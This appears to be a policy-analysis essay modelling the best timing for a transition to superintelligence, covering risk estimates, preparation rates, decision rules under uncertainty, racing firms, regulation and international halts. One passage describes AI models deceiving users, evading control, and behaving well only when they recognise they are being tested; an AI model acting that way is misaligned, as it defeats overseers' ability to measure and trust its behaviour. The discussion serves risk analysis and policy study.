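| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Advanced AI causes extinction or an equally bad outcome | 38% to 51% of respondents said at least 10% |

The range in the last row, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report, comes from different wordings of the question.

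Only McAleese estimates p0 directly, and the estimate is one person's judgment. Ord's 10 percent is based on the assumption that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risk before the technology arrives. Without such work, McAleese thinks the risk might be 90 percent or more. Some work had been done by 2022, so McAleese settles on 50 percent and calls it very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent, which Gan uses, is for development at full speed over 18 months, so it isn't an estimate for crossing today either.

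The surveys combine the danger of the crossing with predictions about whether it will happen, when, and how much preparation will come first, so a forecast can be low even if p0 is high. Suppose the superforecasters' 1 percent refers to a crossing in 2050, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. The risk in 2022 would have been 19 percent. The experts' 6 percent is too high for that rate of preparation, since even a risk of 100 percent in 2022 would fall to 5 percent by 2050. The experts must have expected slower preparation, an earlier crossing or some danger that preparation doesn't remove.

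The follow-up survey defined "artificial general intelligence" as AI that could cheaply replace human labor, or that transformed the world as profoundly as that would. Such a system could arrive well before superintelligence. The tournament's forecasts are also old. Forecasting closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the four years of rapid progress in AI since then could have changed the answers in either direction.

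### How fast preparation works

McAleese estimates that research on preventing misalignment lowers the crossing risk by about one percentage point a year. At that pace, a risk of 50 percent would take 50 years to remove. The yearly rate and the 50 years are the same guess, since each follows from the other, though McAleese presents them as two ways of estimating progress.

McAleese supposes that progress is linear because opposing effects roughly cancel out. Researchers solve the easy problems first, which slows progress, but their numbers are growing, and their work becomes more relevant as it gets clearer which methods will produce superintelligence.

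If the transition risk falls in a straight line rather than along the running example's curve, the best dates are very different. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it waits the full 50 years, because each year of waiting removes ten times as much risk as it adds. For people now alive, the best date is today if their death rate is 2.5 percent a year, and 50 years from now if it is 0.8 percent. But a constant 0.8 percent is far too low over half a century because people age, so their best date lies between the two.

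Other judgments are much more optimistic. The one Gan relies on implies that a year of required safety work would cut the risk nearly in half. No survey in the table above measured how fast people expect the risk to fall, but researchers could easily do this by asking the same people for the risk of a crossing today and the risk of a crossing ten years from now. Someone who answered 40 and 20 percent would be assuming a preparation rate of about 0.07, meaning that the risk falls by about 7 percent a year.

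Measured misbehavior is another possible substitute, but the rate of misbehavior in tests and the probability of catastrophe can move in opposite directions. Suppose testers give successive AI models the same tasks and count how often each one deceives its users or evades their control. If that rate halves from one year's model to the next, r is 0.69 only if the probability of catastrophe halves too. A model that recognizes tests may behave well only while taking them, and a more capable model may misbehave less often but do far more damage when it does.

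The trend can also reverse when developers change how they build or train models. McAleese notes that safety research on one kind of system may be less useful if superintelligence turns out to be another kind. The most dangerous behavior may also first appear in systems that outsiders can't test. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training because of an internal research model's internet access, and a record of how released models behaved would not have included the incident.

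A trend in misbehavior is still useful evidence, especially when misbehavior is increasing. If newer models misbehave more often in tests that older models passed, preparation is probably not keeping up. An improving trend is much weaker evidence about the crossing risk, because it could appear either if the models were becoming safer or if they were getting better at passing tests.

### When the background hazard changes during the wait

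The background hazard could rise or fall before the crossing. In the basic life-expectancy model, the current death rate is what matters at each moment. If the death rate in the running example doubled to 5 percent, the risk threshold would jump from 18.6 to 31.7 percent. If people know that this will happen in year 7, perhaps because a dangerous technology is due then, they should wait and cross just before the death rate rises, when the crossing risk is 24 percent.

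If the death rate is expected to fall, we have to compare the full results of making the transition before the fall and after it. Suppose a treatment for aging will cut the death rate by 90 percent. If the treatment is certain to arrive within about 16 years, it is better to wait for it and then keep preparing until year 32. If it will take longer, too many people will die before it arrives, and it is better to make the transition in year 9.4, as before.

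Such changes have a limited effect on the best pause length in Bostrom's multiphase model, partly because most of the safety gains come early in the pause. A 3 percent discount rate also keeps people impatient even when death rates are very low. At 1.5 percent, a steep fall in death rates leads to longer pauses, especially when the crossing risk is still high after the period of fast progress.

Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to cross eventually, provided that life would be better afterward, people discounted the future and safety kept improving. In the running example, if nobody died before or after a successful crossing and life afterward were twice as good, the best wait would be about 14 years at a discount rate of 3 percent and 20 years at 1.5 percent.

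Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. His doubt is reasonable for the first year or two, but less so for a ten-year pause, which would leave time for the trials.

For humanity as a whole, the tournament forecasts imply a hazard that rises and then falls. Excluding AI, the superforecasters' medians give about 0.001 percent a year up to 2030, 0.013 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.007 percent for the rest of the century. Using this path instead of its average moves humanity's best crossing date by only about a year, because that date falls in the last period, when the hazard is close to the average.

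A danger affects the best timing more if it is concentrated in a single year. McAleese puts the combined step risk from other new technologies at about 8 percent. Suppose all of that risk arrived in one year, and a superintelligence could prevent it. If that year were more than about 17 years away, humanity would do best to cross just before it, when the crossing risk had fallen below 8 percent. If it came sooner, crossing first would be riskier than facing the other technologies without a superintelligence. McAleese discusses crossing first as a "reordering" strategy, but prefers slowing the other technologies, which would leave more time to make AI safe.

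### How far each input moves the date

The next table varies one input at a time, using ranges from the estimates above, and keeps the others at their values in the running example. The low end for the preparation rate is McAleese's one percentage point a year, which is 2 percent of a 50 percent risk, and the high end comes from the judgment behind Gan's model.

| Input | Range | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive |
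|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | – | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| Background extinction hazard (h) | 0.008% to 0.091% a year | 62 to 39 years | 9.3 to 9.1 years |
| Individual death rate (m0) | 0.8% to 2.5% a year | No effect | 19 to 9.4 years |
| Crossing risk today (p0) | 1% to 90% | 7 months to 43 years | None to 15 years |
| Yearly fall in crossing risk | 2% to 50% | 117 to 8 years | None at 2%, 3.9 years at 50%, at most 9.6 years in between |

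The rate of preparation has the least evidence behind it of any input, but it has the largest effect on both the date that maximizes humanity's chance of survival and the gap between that date and the best one for people now alive. If preparation reduces the transition's risk by only 2 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of more than a century, while people now alive would gain most from undergoing the transition today. At 50 percent a year, the two dates are less than five years apart.

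The starting risk matters almost as much at the low end. Someone who thinks a crossing today would carry a 1 percent risk should want to cross within months under either objective, even if they accept every other number in the running example. Better estimates of the risk from natural disasters or nuclear war would matter much less. Halving h delays humanity's best date by about six and a half years and hardly affects the best date for people now alive.

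## Choosing when the numbers are not known

Someone choosing a date has to assume something about the preparation rate, even if the evidence for it is weak. They can average over the possible rates or plan for the worst one.

### Averaging over preparation rates

Suppose the crossing risk is 50 percent today and falls by either 2 or 18 percent a year, with equal odds. The two rates average 10 percent, as in the running example. If w_i is the probability of preparation rate r_i, the expected crossing risk is

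p̄(t) = p0 Σ w_i e^(−r_i t)

The table compares it with the risk when the rate is known to be 10 percent.

| Years from now | Risk at a known 10% a year | Expected risk at 2% or 18% a year | Fall in expected risk over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 31.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 23.9% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.0% |

The averaged curve flattens even though preparation never slows down in either case. The risk soon almost disappears in the fast case, so the slow case makes up a growing share of the expected risk that remains. By year 20 that share is 97 percent, and the averaged curve falls almost as slowly as the risk in the slow case.

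This flattening moves the best date for the life expectancy of people now alive from year 9.4 to year 6.8, because after that the likely gains from waiting no longer make up for the deaths. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it moves the best date for humanity's survival from year 38 to year 83, because a year's wait adds so little danger that it is worth continuing to prepare for decades in case preparation is slow.

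Uncertainty about today's crossing risk has no such effect, because only its average matters. Averaging over background hazards changes little. If h is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 percent, the best date for humanity moves by only a few months.

These dates apply if people commit to a date today and never find out which rate is correct. Knowing the rate from the start would raise life expectancy from 853 to 868 years, or humanity's chance of success from 88 to 91 percent.

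### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Averaging requires a probability for each rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing even odds. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people may treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn. If they prefer it whichever color wins, they can't have a single probability in mind for drawing red from the second, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 percent likely.

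In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that fits such choices. The decision-maker admits a set C of probability distributions, values each option at its lowest expected utility over that set, and picks the option for which this value is highest:

U(f) = min over q in C of E_q[u(f)]

If a bet pays $100 when a red ball is drawn, and the shares of red considered possible for the second urn range from 40 to 60 percent, the rule gives the bet a value of $40 at the second urn and $50 at the first. When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

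Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One is that a hedge between two equally good options is at least as good as either. Another is that mixing each of two options, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome doesn't change which is better.

### When ambiguity hastens action and when it delays it

Fearing the worst can lead someone to take an irreversible step sooner. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example. An investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100, whose value rises or falls by half each period. Money received one period later is worth only a fifth as much. Suppose the value has risen once, to 150. Investing now yields a profit of 5, while waiting yields a profit of 80 if the value rises again. If the chance of that rise is one in two, waiting is worth 8 today, so the investor should wait.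 But if the chance could be as low as one in four, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, and an investor who fears the worst should invest now.

The opposite happens in Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002). Their firm has to build a factory to use a patent, and its later profits depend on whether there is a boom or a slump. Suppose the factory costs 100, earns 30 this year, and earns 150 next year in a boom or 50 in a slump. Ignoring interest, if the chance of a boom is 50 percent, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 25. If the chance could be as low as 30 percent, those values fall to 10 and 15, so the firm should wait. Pessimism reduces the value of building now more than the value of waiting, because a firm that waits can avoid building in a slump.

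The effect of ambiguity on timing depends on which payoff is ambiguous. In the first example, the investor knows what the project is worth once they buy it, so ambiguity affects only the value of waiting. In the second, ambiguity also affects what the firm gets after acting. Miao and Wang show the same contrast for a firm deciding whether to leave an industry, a decision closer to a crossing. Ambiguity about future profits makes the firm leave sooner, while ambiguity about what it would get elsewhere makes it stay longer.

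Worst-case planners can also fail to keep to their own plans. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives a two-period example. A market has either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of rising, the same in both periods. An owner can sell an asset for 3 after a first rise or 1 after a first fall. If the owner keeps it for both periods, it pays 6 if the market has risen once and fallen once, and otherwise nothing. At the start, the owner plans to keep it, which is worth 2.67 on average at either probability. But after a first rise, the worst case is a two-thirds chance of a second rise, so keeping it is worth only 2 and the owner sells for 3.

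An owner who could sell for 2.5 at the start would originally plan to keep the asset. But an owner who foresaw the later change of mind would value waiting at only 2.33 and sell at once. Riedel shows that this conflict disappears if the set of distributions also allows the probability to differ between periods. The owner then behaves like someone who believes the worst-case distribution.

### Caution in the life-expectancy model

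In Bostrom's basic model, the worst case is easy to find because a higher crossing risk today, slower preparation or a higher death rate lowers life expectancy whatever date is chosen. The maxmin date is therefore the best date under the most pessimistic values allowed. These values remain the worst as time passes, so the planner has no reason to abandon the plan.

The table makes the running example more pessimistic in one respect at a time, then in two at once. The pessimistic values are illustrative.

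| Pessimistic assumption | Best date for people now alive | Best date for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 9.4 | Year 38 |
| Crossing risk of 90% today | Year 14.9 | Year 43 |
| Success gives only 60 years of life | Year 19.5 | No effect |
| Individual death rate of 5% a year | Year 4.3 | No effect |
| Background extinction hazard of 1% a year | Year 6.8 | Year 17 |
| Crossing risk falls by only 2% a year | Today | Year 117 |
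| Crossing risk of 90% today, falling by 2% a year | Year 25.5 | Year 146 |

Caution can favor either waiting or crossing sooner. Pessimism about today's crossing risk or the value of success is a reason to wait, as ambiguity about the payoff from acting was for the patent holder, while pessimism about deaths and disasters during the wait favors crossing sooner.

Pessimism about the preparation rate can make the best date to cross earlier or later. In the running example, it makes crossing today best for people now alive. If the crossing risk starts at 90 percent, the same pessimism delays their best date by more than ten years, because the risk is too high to accept and takes longer to fall. It also delays humanity's best date. So an appeal to caution doesn't settle when to cross unless it's clear what the caution is about.

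### Choosing the smallest regret

The maxmin rule leaves out any gains that are possible if the worst case is false. Minimax regret includes them. For each possible preparation rate, a date's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best date for that rate. The planner picks the date whose largest regret across all the rates is smallest.

The next table compares three dates for people now alive when the crossing risk starts at 50 percent.

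| Crossing date | Life expectancy if risk falls 2% a year | If it falls 18% a year | Regret at 2% | Regret at 18% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 700 years | 700 years | 0 | 324 | 324 |
| Year 5 | 682 | 1,011 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Year 10 | 654 | 1,024 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

Maxmin selects today, because 700 is the highest of the three worst outcomes. That choice protects people from losing 18 years of life expectancy if preparation is slow, but they lose more than 300 years if it is fast. Minimax regret selects year 5.

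When the planner can choose any date, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | People now alive | Humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even odds | Year 6.8 | Year 83 |
| Maxmin | Today | Year 117 |
| Minimax regret | Year 5.3 | Year 66 |

The choice of rule matters a good deal, but less than the choice of objective. The earliest date that any rule gives for humanity is almost sixty years later than the latest date for people now alive.

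### A speed limit for a better-informed developer

A regulator may also be unsure what the developer knows. Gan's regulator didn't know how productive safety research would be. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know how the developer learns or how much risk it is willing to take.

The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. The developer raises its level over time and can't reverse an increase. A higher level increases the benefit or the harm. The developer and the regulator both learn about the technology as its level rises and as time passes. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to gamble, perhaps because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

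The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mixture of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's level in each period. The developer pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee over all the ways the developer might learn and all the preferences the model allows. Part of the reason is that the developer may know no more than the regulator, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology directly. The harder part of the proof is showing that the developer's extra knowledge never makes the outcome worse under the cap.

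A one-step example shows why. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to society if the technology is good and −2 if it is bad, but the developer bears only half the harm. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above two-thirds, while the developer will go ahead if it is above one-half. The regulator thinks the chance is 70 percent, so the cap allows the step, with an expected value of 0.1. Now suppose the developer privately learns more, and its estimate drops to 40 percent with probability one-quarter and otherwise rises to 80 percent. It stops in the first case and goes ahead in the second, which raises the expected value to 0.3. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator, whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would also want to stop with the same information.

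The cap is needed when the regulator is less optimistic. At a 60 percent chance that the technology is good, going ahead is worth −0.2 to society, but the developer would still do it.

The developer may also stay below the cap because it wants to learn more first. This helps society too, since a low level leaves more room to respond to bad news.

The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Under other policies, a developer might stop early to try to win easier terms. Under the speed limit, stopping early is a sign that the developer has bad news, so the regulator has no reason to encourage the developer to continue. Some other policies give the same guarantee by rewarding developers for moving up to the cap. A regulator would later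 want to withdraw those rewards, because without them developers with bad news would stop sooner.

The main version of the model has no preparation curve, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to add one by letting a harmful technology become beneficial over time. This happens no faster at higher levels than at lower ones. Both theorems still hold, with a cap that accounts for the value of time spent making the technology safer.

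The guarantee doesn't cover the uncertainty in the rest of this section. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and an account of how the regulator will learn more. If the model includes preparation, the regulator also needs a preparation rate. If these inputs are wrong, the cap will be wrong too. Like Gans's model of learning by use, this model is better suited to harms that society survives than to a single step that might kill everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would enforce them.

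### The case against planning for the worst

A worst-case rule ignores how likely each case is, so its result depends heavily on which cases the planner admits. Suppose a planner acting for people now alive allows for a crossing risk of up to 90 percent today, a yearly fall in that risk as small as 2 percent, and a death rate of up to 5 percent. The maxmin date is then year 12.3. If the planner also allows that preparation might not reduce the risk, the date moves to today. If the crossing risk might also be 99 percent, the planner should never cross.

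The theory doesn't determine which distributions to include. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions imply that a set of distributions exists, but the set is derived from the person's preferences, not from evidence. Nishimura and Ozaki include only distributions close to a central estimate, with a parameter κ setting how close. Choosing κ again requires a judgment about what is plausible.

Minimax regret has the same weakness in a milder form. In the example with yearly falls of 2 or 18 percent, replacing the 2 percent with zero moves the date from year 5.3 to year 3.8.

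Koh and Sanguanmoo share some of these doubts. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they say that worst-case guarantees are often a poor guide to policy, but they defend using them for risky technologies because the worst case there is a natural one, which they call weak optimism. As development continues without a disaster, the developer's confidence grows just fast enough to keep it going, but too slowly to satisfy a regulator who knew the same facts. If the technology is harmful, development goes too far. Without a firm limit, even a small difference between developer and regulator in willingness to take risks can lead to unlimited losses.

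OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without strict regulation, a little learning can be worse than none, because it can lead developers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

That is a good defense of a limit on developers, since a company could easily grow more confident after each safe release. It doesn't justify using the maxmin rule to choose a crossing date, because the worst case may be a preparation rate that hardly anyone believes. It seems better to choose the date by averaging over the plausible rates, then check how much would be lost if the slowest or fastest rate turned out to be right.

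## When no single actor controls the date

A planner who has worked out the best date may be unable to make others keep to it. If any of several governments or companies could carry out the transition alone, it will happen as soon as the least patient of them accepts the risk.

### Actors who fear for themselves

Binder's threshold, h/(h + r), rises with the background hazard, and most actors are in more danger than humanity as a whole. Binder gives the example of a nuclear war that could destroy a government without killing everyone. The government therefore has more reason to hurry toward a technology that might protect it.

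The table applies the formula to the running example. The hazards for the government and the ruler are illustrative. The last column keeps humanity's own hazard at 0.1 percent a year.

| Whose survival the actor cares about | Yearly hazard | Risk threshold | Crossing date | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 0.9% | Year 38 | 95% |
| A government's, under threat of war | 1% | 8.7% | Year 17 | 90% |
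| One average person's | 2.5% | 19% | Year 9 | 80% |
| A ruler's, in serious danger | 5% | 32% | Year 4 | 68% |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. In this model, a yearly hazard of 1.2 percent is enough for an actor to accept a 10 percent risk.

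Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the total risk. The technique might make the transition safe enough for a self-interested actor to go ahead, but still too dangerous to be in humanity's interest.

This can happen, but Binder's condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the crossing risk is 12 percent and the government in the table could cross at any time. It would wait about three years, until the risk fell to 8.7 percent. But if someone published a technique that cut the risk by a third, to 8 percent, the government would cross at once, which is slightly safer than waiting would have been.

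Publishing the technique does harm if the government would otherwise have become more patient before going ahead. Suppose the threat of war unexpectedly ends after two years. Without the technique, the government is still waiting at that point and shares humanity's threshold from then on, so the total risk of catastrophe, including background disasters, is 3.3 percent. Publishing the technique today would raise the total to 8 percent, while publishing it after the threat has passed would lower it to 2.9 percent.

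Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder effect among competing AI companies. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

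### Why companies race toward a bad bet

Companies may also hurry because the first to make the transition could win a large prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when there are more firms in the market, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

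Firms in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In a hypothetical race between two firms, crossing carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 200 for each firm. A successful crossing is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so neither firm would cross if it were alone. But the expected value of losing the race is −80, so each firm would rather win.

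Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change this preference. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, winning is still 60 better than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about the timing of deployment. The loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so increasing it doesn't deter any of them.

The cancellation depends on the rival crossing anyway. Suppose each firm has an even chance of winning, and a firm that stops might persuade its rival to stop too. With a loss of 200, racing is worth −50 on average, and stopping is better if the chance of persuading the rival is above 37.5 percent. With a loss of 2,000, a 4 percent chance is enough.

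In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a shared danger arises whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they keep pace with safety without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last.

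Even then, the firms may accept far more danger than the public would, because in the model a disaster costs them only their profits. Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then lowers profit growth by two percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the firms only if racing carries a disaster hazard above about 2 percent a year. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

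### What could slow the race

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer, and the risk falls; above it, the risk rises. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

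In the model, binding commitments to safety can also help, because if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. So can a cautious public project, which would encourage private firms to be more careful. Each of these policies helps only in some circumstances.

Gan's figures suggest rivals might not slow down much when one company does. If three racing companies all followed the rule that maximized their joint value, development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. If only one company showed the same restraint, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these results aren't independent evidence that companies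 race this hard.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace because the accord sets no limit on speed.

### How a pause can miss the best date

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several would move the transition to a worse date.

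A pause can come too early, before the months in which Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive.

Development can also continue in secret or in less careful countries. Suppose a careful developer in the running example could cross in year 5, which would give people now alive a life expectancy of 875 years. If it pauses instead, and a rival crosses in year 7 after lowering the risk by only 5 percent a year, life expectancy falls to 771 years because the crossing is later and more dangerous.

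Hardware may accumulate during a pause. In Gan's model, two years of growth in computing power would let developers advance four times as fast from the same starting point. Bostrom worries that such a jump would be riskier than steady progress and would leave people less time to learn from weaker systems.

Finally, a temporary pause can become permanent. In the running example, waiting until year 9.4 is better for people now alive than crossing today only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below 24 percent. For humanity's survival, waiting until year 38 is better as long as that chance is below 48 percent, even if a permanent ban would mean eventual extinction.

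### Who does the pausing

Bostrom finds a pause least worrying when the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause requires no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. But a lead of a few months allows only a few months of extra work.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it would also be more likely to last too long. If it exempted national security, it might push AI work into the military, where there could be less public oversight and less competent safety work. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Some politicians want a permanent ban from the start, as in the proposed US law on superintelligence that Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

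An international ban could also cover military projects and leave developers no other country to move to. For the same reason, Bostrom considers it the option most likely to become permanent, and he fears that its enforcement system could turn totalitarian. If enforcement were weak, only the least cooperative states would continue development. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers are idle.

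### The case for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a short or partial pause isn't enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

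Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and inspections.

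The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After ten years at that rate, a developer would need about 59,000 times less computation, and monitoring large data centers would no longer be enough. They think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations.

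In the made-up race above, verification alone would be enough to sustain an agreement at first, because winning is worth −20 and each firm would hold back if it could be sure the other would. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. But once preparation lowers the crossing risk below one-third, winning has a positive value, and a firm gains by crossing secretly even if its rival holds back. The agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt a forbidden project.

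They want the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody can be confident that would be enough, and leaders could end a long halt early. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it.

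One argument against waiting for Bostrom's late pause is that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a system, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Chips will also have spread further by then, and states may have built secret facilities.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt, and that a secret project might eventually force leaders to choose between ending the agreement and letting someone else build superintelligence first.

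Scher and colleagues' answer on how long a halt should last is persuasive if the aim is humanity's survival. Suppose a halt slows preparation, because researchers can't study more advanced systems, and the crossing risk falls by only 2 percent a year. Waiting 117 years would still give humanity an 85 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for crossing today. But people now alive would have a life expectancy of about 110 years instead of 700. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, but that judgment doesn't determine how many deaths during the wait would be acceptable to reduce it.

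### Putting it off again and again

A halt can outlast its purpose even if nobody wants it to be permanent. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, also called present bias.

Suppose preparation has stopped helping. Crossing brings an immediate upheaval that people consider as bad as losing three months of life, and each year of delay adds a loss of two months. Decision-makers count anything after today at half its value. Crossing today therefore means a loss of three months, while crossing next year seems to mean a loss of half of five months, or two and a half. They postpone, and a year later they face the same choice and postpone again. But when they compare year 10 with year 11 in advance, they prefer year 10, because both losses are in the future and are halved equally, so they can sincerely plan to cross and never do it.

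The same thing can happen without present bias if new people keep taking over the decision. The delay in the running example eventually ends if a 42-year-old woman is always in charge, but it would never end if a 21-year-old woman always were, because her yearly risk of dying is already lower than the one Bostrom assumes after a successful transition.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over the date. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would make indefinite delay less likely, but it would also give them a date by which to prepare for a new race.
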